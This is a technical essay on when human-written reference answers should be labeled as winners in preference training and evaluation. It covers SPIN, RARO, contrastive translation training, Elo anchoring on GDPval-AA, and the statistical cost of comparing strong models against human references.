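An early use of automatic labels was in video games. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents on nine games without showing them the score. An expert game tester first recorded a few demonstrations, which the agents learned to imitate. The agents then improved by reinforcement learning, using a reward model fitted to comparisons between 1.7-second clips of play. In most experiments, a program that knew the true score made the comparisons.

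The first 500 comparisons were between clips of the agent's early play. In some runs, the researchers also paired each of those 1,000 clips with a random clip from the demonstrations and automatically labeled the demonstration as better. On the schedule with the most labels, this added 1,000 labels to the 6,800 ordinary ones.

The automatic labels helped in Private Eye, Hero and Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent has to explore a lot before it finds any reward. They hurt in Breakout and made no significant difference in the other games. The Breakout demonstrator averaged only 38 points and never tunneled behind the wall, while agents trained with the automatic labels averaged 85. But a weak demonstrator didn't always do harm. In Pong, the demonstrator lost by an average of 8 points, but the labels made little difference and the agents won by about 19.

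Two features of the design probably limited the damage. The researchers created the automatic labels only once, when the agent was still a crude imitator and the demonstrations usually were better. They also assumed that 10% of all labels were random, and fitted the reward model with

$$\hat P_e = 0.9\,\hat P + 0.05$$

in place of its predicted probability $\hat P$. Suppose the other labels have put the agent's clip ahead by 4. An automatic label in favor of the demonstration then pulls on that gap only about a quarter as hard as it would without the allowance for random labels.

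### Self-play fine-tuning

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, rely on automatic labels for the whole of training. Their method, SPIN, starts from a model that has already been through supervised fine-tuning and reuses the same dataset. Each round has four steps:

1. The current policy $\pi_t$ writes an answer $y'$ to each prompt $x$.
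2. The developer pairs $y'$ with the dataset's own answer $y$.
3. Training looks for a new policy $\pi$ that minimizes

$$L=\mathbb{E}\left[\ell\left(\lambda\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}-\lambda\log\frac{\pi(y'\mid x)}{\pi_t(y'\mid x)}\right)\right],\qquad \ell(z)=\log(1+e^{-z})$$

4. The new policy replaces $\pi_t$ and writes the answers for the next round.

The expression inside $\ell$ measures how much more the new policy has raised the probability of the dataset's answer than the probability of the old policy's answer. Since $\log(1+e^{-z})$ equals $-\log\sigma(z)$, this is the direct preference optimization (DPO) loss, with the dataset's answer as the winner of every pair and the previous round's policy as the frozen model.

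Training stops when the policy's answers have the same distribution as the dataset's. Swapping $y$ and $y'$ then doesn't change the average loss, but it turns $z$, the expression inside $\ell$, into $-z$. The average loss is therefore the average of $\tfrac12[\ell(z)+\ell(-z)]$, which can't fall below $\ell(0)=\log 2$ because $\ell$ is convex. An unchanged policy has $z=0$ on every pair, so it already achieves this minimum. Chen and colleagues also prove that if the two distributions differ, there is some $\lambda$ for which the policy can still reduce its loss by changing.

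Nothing in this argument depends on whether the dataset's answers are good. The paper acknowledges that a fixed human target puts a ceiling on performance, but "ceiling" is too mild a word, because a policy that starts above the target gets pulled down to it. Under ideal conditions the next policy is

$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)\propto \pi_t(y\mid x)\left(\frac{p_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\lambda}$$

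where $p_{\text{data}}$ is the distribution of the dataset's answers. Suppose 20% of the dataset's summaries mislead the reader, like the TL;DR about the first date, and only 5% of the policy's do. One round of training would have this effect:

| $\lambda$ | Misleading summaries after one round |
|---|---|
| 2 | 10% |
| 1 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 54% |

With $\lambda=0.5$ the update overshoots, and the policy becomes much worse than the people it is imitating. The next round would bring it back to 5%. A real network won't follow the formula exactly, but the pull is in the same direction.

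In the paper's experiments, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 50,000 prompts improved its average on six benchmarks from 58.14 to 63.16 over four rounds. The first round added 2.66 points, the second 1.32, and later rounds less. After two rounds, it scored higher than a model trained from the same starting point with ordinary DPO on about 62,000 comparisons judged by GPT-4. In one example, the starting model answered a question about commuting in Southampton with precise percentages that it had probably made up. The dataset's answer said that it had no current data and that buses were traditionally the most popular option. After one round of training, the model no longer gave percentages.

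These results provide little evidence about human references, though, because the dataset's answers came from UltraChat, a collection of dialogues produced with OpenAI's models. The paper describes them as human. SPIN was therefore training the policy on a stronger model's answers, which probably were better than the policy's own most of the time. The experiments didn't include a policy that started out better than its target.

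### A critic that looks for the expert

RARO, a newer method from *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025), trains a critic along with the policy. The critic sees an expert's answer and the policy's answer to the same question, and must identify the expert's answer or declare a tie. It earns a reward of 1 for finding the expert's answer, and the policy earns 1 when the critic picks the policy's answer by mistake. One language model plays both roles. The method is meant for tasks where nobody can write an automatic checker.

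When the critic declares a tie, it and the policy each earn a partial reward. On the mathematics tasks, the critic's reward for a tie was 0.55, so it should pick an answer only when it is more than 55% sure. This lets it stop pushing the policy once it can't tell the two answers apart. After about 150 training steps, the critic declared a tie roughly 70% of the time. A small model's accuracy on the DeepMath dataset was 41.3% with the tie option and 38.6% without it. Accuracy fell to 36.9% when the critic saw one answer at a time, with no expert answer for comparison.

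The table compares RARO with the best of the other methods that work without a checker, and with training that uses one:

| Task and model size | Source of expert answers | RARO | Best other method | With a checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5B | GPT-5 | 54.4% | 40.7% | 57.7% |
| DeepMath, 7B | Answers in the dataset | 57.5% | 49.3% | 66.2% |
| Poetry, 7B | Published poets | 25.0% | 5.9% | – |

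The first two rows give accuracy on arithmetic puzzles and mathematics problems. The poetry row gives the win rate against the human poem, as judged by GPT-5 (the paper doesn't mention ties). Only the poetry task used human-written answers. GPT-5 may be biased toward machine-written text, which would make the 25.0% win rate too high, but it also judged the other methods' poems, so this bias is less likely to explain RARO's lead over them.

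One of those other methods resembled SPIN. It ran three rounds of DPO with the expert's answer as the winner of every pair, and additional rounds often lowered performance. Its accuracy on Countdown was 40.4% after the first round and about 32% after the second and third. With a 1.5B model, its average poetry score on a 100-point scale fell from 48.6 to 10.3, then rose to 29.3. Cai and colleagues also had stability problems when training RARO on poetry, with rewards oscillating even as the poems improved overall.

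RARO still treats the expert's answer as the one to copy. The critic earns its reward for identifying the expert's answer, whether or not that answer is better. If a policy's explanation were clearer than the expert's, the critic could use that clarity to tell them apart, and the policy would lose reward. A policy that wins 25% of the time against published poets probably doesn't have this problem often, so the experiments don't show how serious it would be.

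Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that labeling all expert text as good and all policy text as bad teaches a critic to recognize style instead of sound reasoning. In their method, a solution from the policy counts as good if its final answer matches the expert's and bad if it doesn't. They also add damaged copies of the expert's solutions to the bad examples. The good and bad examples then both include text from the expert and the policy, so authorship alone no longer predicts the label.

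The method did better than supervised fine-tuning in seven of nine combinations of model and dataset, though that count uses the best of three versions of the method for each combination. On grade-school mathematics problems with human-written solutions, one 7B model solved 85.8% with the method and 70.1% with fine-tuning. In the worst case, a Llama model scored 43.3% on a broad science test, compared with 47.2% for fine-tuning. The method needs short final answers to compare, so it wouldn't work for poems or summaries.

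### The same labels in a detector

The clearest sign that these labels are ambiguous is that Dai, Jiang and Deng (2025), in *HLPD*, used them to build a detector of machine-edited writing. They had GPT-3.5 polish, rewrite or expand human texts, or generate new ones, and trained a language model to prefer the human original every time. With $x_h$ for the human text and $x_m$ for the machine's version, the model learns to increase

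$$\big[\log p_\theta(x_h)-\log p_\theta(x_m)\big]-\big[\log p_{\text{ref}}(x_h)-\log p_{\text{ref}}(x_m)\big]$$

where $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before training. SPIN's loss contains the same difference. The main change is that Dai and colleagues leave out the sigmoid, so the push on a pair doesn't weaken as the gap grows.

The detector classifies a new text by comparing its probability under the trained model with the probabilities of slightly altered versions. Human writing should score relatively high and machine-revised writing relatively low. On texts revised by GPT models, the detector's AUROC was 15% higher in relative terms than that of ImBD, an earlier detector. AUROC measures accuracy as the chance that a detector ranks a random machine-revised text as more suspicious than a random human one.

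ImBD had been trained on the same human source texts with the preference reversed, so that its model favored machine style, and this also produced a working detector. Training on the labels teaches a model to tell human from machine writing, whichever one the developers call "preferred". The developers didn't have to believe that the human originals were better written, and GPT-3.5 may well have improved some of them.

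SPIN and the detector differ mainly in the pairs they use. A model can learn something about honesty from a pair that contrasts a made-up statistic with an honest admission of ignorance, but if the two texts say much the same thing, it can learn little except cues to their source. A developer who labels pairs automatically usually has some of each kind and no record of which are which.

### Letting the human translation lose

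Some translation researchers score the human answer like any other candidate. *Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Xu, Sharaf and colleagues, 2024) compared three translations of each sentence: a human one from the FLORES-200 dataset, one by GPT-4 and one by ALMA, the model the researchers wanted to improve. Two automatic metrics, KIWI-XXL and XCOMET, scored each translation against the source sentence alone. The translation with the highest average score became the preferred answer, the one with the lowest became the rejected answer, and the researchers discarded the third.

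The human translation could therefore be the rejected one. The paper reports that human translations made up 17–27% of the preference data, depending on the language, but not how many of them were rejected. Its win rates do give a range for translation into English. By KIWI-XXL's scores, ALMA beat the human version on 73% of sentences, and GPT-4 did on 79%. The human version came last only when both models beat it. That must have happened on at least 53% of sentences, because the two rates add up to 152.7% before rounding, and on at most 73%, because ALMA didn't win more often than that.

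| Direction and metric | ALMA beat the human | GPT-4 beat the human | Human version came last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Into English, KIWI-XXL | 73% | 79% | 53–73% |
| Into English, XCOMET | 60% | 54% | 14–54% |
| From English, KIWI-XXL | 42% | 49% | 0–42% |
| From English, XCOMET | 35% | 38% | 0–35% |

The actual selection averaged the two metrics, so the true rejection rates could differ somewhat. But a rule that the human translation always wins would still have disagreed with these metrics very often.

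The results for translation into English make the human references look worse than they should. The FLORES sentences were originally written in English, and professionals translated them into the other languages, so when a model translates from Chinese into English, the human "reference" is the original sentence. The paper's example of a flawed reference is "It is Martelly's fifth CEP in four years", which leaves out the full name of the electoral council that appears in the Chinese. The Chinese translator probably added the name to help readers, so it would be unfair to count its absence from the English as the writer's mistake.

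Training on these pairs raised ALMA's scores. Xu and colleagues tested it on sentences from a translation competition:

| Average KIWI-XXL score | Human reference | ALMA before | ALMA after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Into English | 80.10 | 81.50 | 82.43 |
| From English | 83.47 | 82.66 | 85.74 |

Ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred translations scored lower, at 81.99 into English and 82.42 from English. The new loss drops DPO's frozen model and adds a term that raises the probability of the preferred translation, so the gain in translating from English can't be attributed to the choice of pairs alone.

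An obvious objection is that KIWI-XXL also helped to choose the training pairs. If the metric favors machine-written text, it would reject good human translations and then reward ALMA for learning the same taste. The researchers gave several answers:

- Choosing pairs with only one of the metrics raised scores on the other too. This is weak evidence because the two are closely related, but BLEURT, a metric from outside that family, also rose.
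- DPO and fine-tuning on the same pairs often failed to raise the scores, so the researchers doubt that their method could have done so merely by exploiting a bias. This isn't convincing, since one method may exploit a bias that others don't.
- Bilingual speakers rated 400 translations from Chinese by the old and new models on a scale from 0 to 6, without knowing which was which. The average rose from 4.86 to 5.16. The new model won 37.5% of comparisons, lost 22.2% and tied the rest.

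The human ratings are good evidence that ALMA improved, at least in that direction. They don't show whether so many human translations deserved to score below the machine ones, because the raters never saw the human versions. The metrics don't seem to be consistently biased toward machine text, since they mostly scored the human version higher for translations from English, but they could still have a smaller bias.

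A different metric can reject human translations because they cover too little of the source text. In *Word Alignment as Preference for Machine Translation*, Wu, Nagata and colleagues (2024) wanted to stop translations from omitting or inventing content. They compared human translations with ones from ChatGPT and DeepL, using a program that matches words in the translation to words in the source. They preferred the translation that covered the largest share of the source words, rejected the one that covered the smallest, and dropped pairs whose coverage differed by less than five points.

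Most of the preferred translations came from ChatGPT, and a significant portion of the human ones were rejected. The rejected human translations weren't necessarily bad, since a good translator may replace five words with two or restructure a sentence so that few of its words match up with the original. Wu and colleagues report fewer omissions and invented details after training, but the results for overall quality were mixed. BLEU, which counts phrases shared with a human translation, rose slightly, while COMET, a learned measure of quality, fell. Roughly the opposite happened after ALMA's training. When translating from English, its BLEU score fell from 31.9 to 27.0, and its score on a version of COMET rose from 87.0 to 87.7.

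Scoring every candidate with a metric assumes that the metric is right instead of assuming that the human answer wins. This is usually an improvement, because developers can test a metric against human judgments and change it.

### Checking the assumption

Automatically labeling the human answer as the winner is safest when the human is an expert and the policy is still bad at the task. For the best system in February 2026, this rule would have been right on 96% of the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects. But it would have been wrong or unjustified in 85% of GPT-5.5's comparisons with experts on GDPval. Experienced professionals produced both sets of references, so a writer's credentials aren't enough to tell whether the rule is safe.

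A developer can check whether the human-written references beat the model's answers by collecting a few hundred human judgments. The developer draws prompts at random, samples an answer to each from the current policy, and has labelers compare it with the reference without knowing which is which. If the reference wins 180 of 200 comparisons, the true rate is probably between 86% and 94%. Separate win rates for each kind of prompt are also useful, because references that win 90% of comparisons overall may still lose on most coding questions.

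Labelers' inconsistency limits this number. At the summarization project's level of agreement, even a reference that is better on every prompt would win only about 84% of single judgments, or about 93% of majority votes among three labelers. A result in the low 80s from single judgments is therefore close to the limit and less concerning than it may seem. If the result is near 50%, automatic labels are little better than guesses.

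The result of this check also becomes outdated, because each successful round of training improves the policy but not the references. Developers should therefore repeat the check before they create new labels. Ibarz and colleagues avoided the problem by labeling only the agent's earliest play. SPIN creates new labels in every round, and these are increasingly likely to be wrong as training continues.

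Pairs in which labelers preferred the policy's answer are the most useful to keep. A developer can hold them out of training and then score them with the reward model, or with SPIN's log-ratio if there is no reward model. If the human answer scores higher in nearly all of them, the model has probably learned to recognize human writing rather than good answers.

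## What fails and what survives when references stop winning

A human answer that loses nine comparisons out of ten is still almost as useful for detecting drift as before. But it is a poor way to rank strong models, and automatically labeling it the winner does harm.

### The drift check and the zero point

The frozen-pair check still works when references stop beating the current model, because it compares them only with an old model's answers, and that pair is as closely matched as ever.

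A steady rate is now weaker evidence, though. The choice between two accurate, well-organized answers may depend on tone or on how many caveats a reader wants, and comparing two clumsy old summaries won't reveal a change in those tastes.

Labelers also agree less often when two answers are similar, according to *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's account of training an earlier family of chat models. Its reward model for helpfulness predicted labelers' choices 80.7% of the time when they had called one answer significantly better, but only 54.7% when they had called the difference negligible or were unsure. Labelers can therefore be consistent on an old, easy pair but still be inconsistent on the pairs that matter for training.

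A developer can add a newer frozen pair, made of saved answers from two retired versions of the policy, and run it alongside the old pair for a few batches. Neither answer has to be human-written. But if both are machine-written, the developer can't use the pair to detect whether labelers are growing fonder of machine-written style. Labelers who read model prose all day might well acquire that taste, which is a reason to keep one pair with a human answer.

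*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) proposes checking annotators without a reference, by monitoring whether they are consistent with themselves rather than whether they agree with an expert. This suits preference data because two people can legitimately disagree. However, the check is aimed at careless work, and it can miss labelers whose standards change slowly, since they can still agree with themselves from one day to the next.

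The zero of the reward scale survives too, because it is only a convention. Subtracting the references' average score works equally well whether they win half their comparisons or a twentieth. But if the developer stops comparing references with current answers, the data no longer show how far below the policy the references belong. One reward model might put them 3 points below and the next one 6 points below, and the policy would seem to have improved by 3 points when nothing had changed. If the reward is a sigmoid of the policy's lead over a reference, it also rises very little with further improvement once the lead is that large.

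Developers can set a rough minimum standard without human-written answers. For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues let annotators mark both responses as invalid, and they kept any sample with such a vote out of reward-model training. This identifies unacceptable answers but doesn't help measure how good the acceptable ones are.

### Telling 90% from 93%

Suppose a model beats the references 90% of the time and its successor beats them 93% of the time. Under Bradley-Terry, the successor's lead over the older model is

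$$\log\frac{0.93}{0.07}-\log\frac{0.90}{0.10}\approx 2.59-2.20=0.39,\qquad \sigma(0.39)\approx 0.596$$

The successor should therefore win 59.6% of direct comparisons with the older model. That is nearly the rate at which OpenAI's small feedback model beat Reddit users in 2020, but the successor's win rate against the references is only three points higher than the older model's.

To detect those three points with 80% power at the 5% level, the formula from the drift check requires about 1,350 comparisons for each model, or 2,700 in total. If labelers compare the two models directly, the developer only has to distinguish 59.6% from 50%:

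$$n=\frac{\big(1.96\sqrt{0.25}+0.84\sqrt{0.596\times 0.404}\big)^2}{(0.596-0.5)^2}\approx 210$$

For GDPval, where experts took over an hour per comparison, this would be the difference between 210 hours of grading and 2,700.

The next table keeps the lead at 0.39 and changes only how far both models are ahead of the references:

| Older model's win rate | Successor's win rate | Comparisons needed in total |
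|---|---|---|
| 50% | 59.6% | about 830 |
| 80% | 85.5% | about 1,500 |
| 90% | 93.0% | about 2,700 |
| 95% | 96.6% | about 5,200 |
| 99% | 99.3% | about 25,000 |

Even with an evenly matched reference, a developer needs four times as many comparisons as in a direct test, because they have to estimate two win rates and both estimates add error. The number of comparisons needed rises further as the references fall behind.

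Careless labels make this worse. If labelers choose at random on one comparison in ten, the observed win rates shrink to 86% and 88.7%, and the direct test takes about 260 comparisons while the indirect one takes about 4,700. Using the same prompts for both models helps if they tend to lose to the reference on the same prompts. Without careless labels, if the two verdicts differ on only 8% of prompts, the indirect test needs about 1,400 comparisons, which is still nearly seven times as many as the direct test needs.

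The 59.6% figure may be too low if the two models are versions of the same model. In Chatbot Arena, Bakshi and colleagues found that preferences between versions of one model were 1.37 times as strong as expected from the models' scores. That multiplier would raise the successor's win rate to 63% and cut the direct test to about 110 decisive comparisons, which would take around 200 votes because voters called 44% of such pairs a tie. The multiplier is uncertain, with an interval from 1.20 to 1.76, and it drops to 1.19 if each tie counts as half a win. For some pairs, the gap between expected and actual results is larger. Based on the scores, yi-large-preview should have beaten yi-large 55% of the time, but it won 65% of their 229 decisive votes.

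In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) measured how much resolution is lost when models are compared only with a single anchor model. They had language models judge every pairing of 22 models on 750 prompts, which gave a full ranking. They then used each of the 22 models in turn as the anchor and ranked the models again using only the comparisons with it. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the mid-ranking Gemma 3 27B reproduced the full ranking best, with a rank correlation of 0.957. The worst anchor was o3, the strongest model, at 0.818. Llama 4 Maverick, a weak model, was almost as bad at 0.827.

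The reason is the same as in the calculation above. On about 500 of the 750 prompts, o3 beat every other model, so knowing which model won didn't help rank the others. Don-Yehiya and colleagues estimate that, to detect a 55–45 lead, a developer needs 617 prompts on which the two models get different verdicts against the anchor. Getting that many takes 1,372 prompts in total with o3 as the anchor and 1,012 with o3 Mini, the most informative anchor. Both totals are more than the benchmark has. None of the anchors was human, but a human reference that nearly always loses has the same problem as a very weak model used as an anchor.

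### The wrong label

If labelers prefer a model's answer to the human-written reference in 93% of comparisons, labels that automatically favor the reference contradict the labelers' judgment 93% of the time.

The same labels make more sense if the developer wants answers that resemble people's, perhaps to simulate how forum users would reply. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* tried this by pairing each human response with one from the unchanged chat model and training the model to prefer the human one. It also fine-tuned models directly on human responses. Direct fine-tuning made the answers harder to tell from people's in all four evaluations and brought their length and variety closer to those of human answers. Preference training had smaller or less consistent effects. It favors human examples without teaching the model how often people give each kind of answer, so direct fine-tuning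 is a better use of the human text even when the goal is to resemble people.

### Models as anchors

When human-written references stop winning, the obvious replacement is answers from a better model. Patwardhan and colleagues planned for this in designing GDPval. They list among its advantages that it has no upper limit, since increasingly strong models could become the baseline once the experts fall behind.

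Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, has since gone through a version of this change with GDPval-AA, its own ranking based on GDPval's 220 public tasks. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) set human performance at 1000 on an Elo scale, which is the Bradley-Terry scale in different units. A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one:

$$P(a\text{ beats }b)=\frac{1}{1+10^{-(R_a-R_b)/400}}$$

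These were the leading scores, with the chance of beating the human work that the formula implies:

| Model | Elo | Implied chance of beating human work |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1818 | 99.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1638 | 97.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1531 | 95.5% |

The top two models are less than two points apart in the last column, though the same ratings imply that Fable 5 would beat Opus 4.8 in 74% of direct comparisons.

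The human anchor at 1000 also meant less than it seems to, because language models judged the comparisons. By OpenAI's figures, the experts won 15.1% of their comparisons with GPT-5.5, but the Elo scores imply that they would win only 4.5%. Different tools and settings could explain part of that gap, and Elo scores depend on many comparisons, not only those between GPT-5.5 and humans. But the language models judging the answers may also share the preference for machine-written text that Żatuchin describes, and a human anchor can't correct for that without human judges.

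In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) announced that it had re-anchored the scale to make ratings more stable as new models arrived. Version 2.1 fixes the scale by giving DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at its highest reasoning setting, a score of 1600. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash or Claude Opus 5 judges each comparison between two models' work. The change moved the scores but largely preserved the models' order.

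DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is the anchor, but it only fixes the numbering of the ratings. The other models don't all have to be compared with it, which avoids most of the problem that Don-Yehiya and colleagues found. After an initial round that spreads comparisons evenly, the system favors pairs of models with similar ratings. A benchmark that does use one common opponent should use a model from the middle of the field, so the advice to use "increasingly strong models" is good only if it means models stronger than the human writers, not the strongest available.

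By late November, Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* listed Claude Opus 5.5 at 1866, Meta's Muse Wonder Full at 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 1856. Each score has a margin of about 26 points either way, so the order of the three is uncertain. GDPval was built to measure how models compare with professionals such as lawyers and nurses, but the scores in this version no longer show that.

Scores from different versions are also easy to mix up. systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2* gives Claude Opus 4.8 about 1890 points on the original scale and 1638 on the human-anchored one. The judges and the limits on the models' work changed between versions, so subtracting a constant wouldn't convert one score into the other.

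A model can also disappear or change. When Artificial Analysis published its June results, the top-ranked Claude Fable 5 was unavailable. If it had been the anchor, developers could have kept using its saved answers but couldn't have collected its answers to new prompts. A model with downloadable weights, such as DeepSeek V4 Pro, is safer because anyone can keep a copy. Even then, the exact version matters. The November leaderboard includes a later DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, labeled 1017, with a score of 1746. Anyone who reran "DeepSeek V4.1 Flash" and got the later version would place every other model 146 points too low.

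A developer who still wants to score the current model relative to human answers can compare those answers with an older model that is only somewhat better, then compare the older model with the current one. Splitting an 800-point gap into two steps of 400 roughly halves the variance of the estimate for the same total number of comparisons. A direct comparison would produce only about ten human wins per thousand, so a few careless labels could change the estimate a lot. The two-step method assumes that Bradley-Terry score differences add up across the steps, and its result is independent of models' judgments only if humans judge the comparisons.

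### Human edits of model answers

For Llama 2, Meta's researchers compared 180 human-written examples with samples from a model fine-tuned on such examples, and found the model's answers often competitive. They concluded that paying people to write whole answers was a poor use of annotators' time, so they stopped at 27,540 written examples and put more effort into comparisons between two model answers. They eventually collected over 1.4 million comparisons.

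*Llama 2* argues that people judge answers better than they write them. Annotators' writing varies a lot, and a model trained to imitate it learns the bad examples along with the good. The skill of the best annotators also limits what the model can learn. But people can recognize a good answer that they couldn't have written. The paper concludes that "supervised data may no longer be the gold standard". The developers' hand check of 180 examples is weak evidence for this, though most later results support it.

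A year later, Meta found another use for annotators' writing. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how annotators chose between answers from two different models and were then encouraged to improve the one they had chosen. Some prompts therefore have three answers, in the order

$$\text{edited} > \text{chosen} > \text{rejected}$$

This is a more sensible automatic label than "human beats model". The editor starts from the better answer and tries to improve it, whereas someone writing from scratch may never have seen an answer that good. The two texts also share most of their words, so the reward model has fewer clues to authorship and is more likely to learn from what the editor changed.

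Labeling an edit as better than its original is still an assumption, and it becomes less safe as models improve. In the 2020 summarization project, other people usually preferred the edited summaries. But in HealthBench, physicians who started with replies from April 2025 models didn't improve them on average. A developer who ranked each of those edits above its original would have trained the reward model on changes that, on average, made no difference. Having a second person compare a sample of edits with the originals, without knowing which is which, would show whether the ranking still holds.

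Edited answers also depend on the models that drafted them. An editor who corrects a date may never notice that the answer missed the point of the question, because the draft already determines what the answer is about. Llama 3's annotators could either edit the text themselves or tell the model what to improve, so an "edited" answer might contain no words written by a person.

An expert who works with AI from the start could produce a much stronger reference. Llama 3's edits come close to this, although the annotators improved a finished answer rather than planning one. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated how much time an expert would save by trying the model first. That workflow would also produce files that could serve as references.

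References written by experts with a model's help would have a useful meaning in human terms. If the model working alone wins half its comparisons with these experts, they are adding nothing that judges can detect. But this meaning goes out of date quickly, because "an expert with GPT-5" is a different standard from "an expert with GPT-6". Once a company withdraws the model, nobody can write new references to the old standard. The developer should at least record which model the expert used and how long the expert worked, and keep the model's drafts. Without the drafts, no one can tell whether a reference is an expert's work or a model's answer that an expert approved.

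### Written criteria

Experts can also list what a good answer must contain and let others check for it, which doesn't require them to write a better answer than the model's. Surge AI's GDP.pdf, a test of reading long professional documents, has 100 tasks and 1,275 criteria written by experts. A model gets credit for a task only if it meets every criterion for that task. When Artificial Analysis added the test to its index in September, GPT-6 Astra led with 33.2%.

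This scoring separates strong models clearly. With about 13 criteria per task, a score of 33.2% corresponds to meeting each criterion roughly 92% of the time, if the criteria are met independently. Raising that rate to 96% would raise the score to about 59%. A win rate against human answers that models already beat separates them less, because a large improvement moves it by only a few points.

However, we can't tell how 33.2% compares with human performance until someone grades experts' answers by the same criteria. A professional who knows the subject well might score 90% or 20%. The rubric is also only partly independent of language models, because experts wrote the criteria but a model decides whether an answer meets them. Artificial Analysis warns that its GDP.pdf scores aren't directly comparable with Surge's, because the two use different judges and prepare the documents differently.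 If a company withdraws the judge model, the written criteria remain, but the old scores may not be reproducible.

The bigger problem is that experts don't write down everything they care about. Harvey, a legal AI company, has a benchmark of 120 private tasks with 44 to 90 criteria each. But when Harvey had experts compare answers, fabricated content was a primary reason for choosing between two otherwise thorough ones. Artificial Analysis then worked with Harvey on a new version that checks each document against its sources and gives no credit for a task if the check finds a significant fabrication. The comparisons had revealed a gap in the rubric, so a developer who switches to rubrics should keep collecting some comparisons.

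### Whether to keep paying for human answers

There is a good case for dropping human references when ranking strong models. Direct comparisons need less than a tenth as many judgments in the 90% and 93% example, and nobody has to spend seven hours writing a reference first. A ranking made without human answers can also reflect more than style. In *Correct Looks Better*, Remeli and Hardt (2026) found that on tasks with known correct answers, rankings from pairwise comparisons agreed strongly with rankings by accuracy. That is reassuring about the order of models, but it doesn't show how any of them compare with people.

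Human-written references should arguably be dropped from reward-model training too. References that lose 93% of their comparisons give the reward model little information about quality and strengthen any bias against human-looking text. Annotators for Llama 2, Llama 3 and HelpSteer3-Preference compared answers from two different models or model variants. These accounts date from 2023 to 2025, and leading labs may work differently now.

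References are most worth keeping where experts still beat models. On the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, the references beat the best system 96% of the time in February 2026, so they were still examples of work models couldn't do. A developer who dropped every reference because a model won 90% of comparisons overall could lose the ones worth learning from.

Human answers are also valuable as a check because so much else in the process now comes from models. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), language models labeled preference pairs using nearly the same guidelines as the human annotators, along with up to eight examples from a gold-standard set. If models write both answers and choose between them, a habit they all share, such as needless jargon, may never count against any of them. A person's answer doesn't have that habit by default, but a person still has to do the judging,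 since a model judge may prefer the jargon.

Some reference answers remain useful even when people prefer the models' answers, because they are used only to check correctness. In AA-AnalystAgent, a data-analysis test from Artificial Analysis, each of the 80 questions has a human-written reference answer that the model can't see. The grader only checks whether the model's answer matches it. A correct figure from a balance sheet stays correct however good the models become, and the company checks the reference answers independently before using them.

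When a model wins 93% of its comparisons against human answers, the other 7% may be the most useful part of the data, because they could show the developer what the model still does badly. In a thousand comparisons, labelers would prefer the human answer 70 times. Many of those choices would be mistakes, about 50 of them if labelers choose at random one time in ten. Two more labelers could each judge the 70 pairs again, adding 140 judgments, and an expert could then read the few cases in which the human answer keeps winning.
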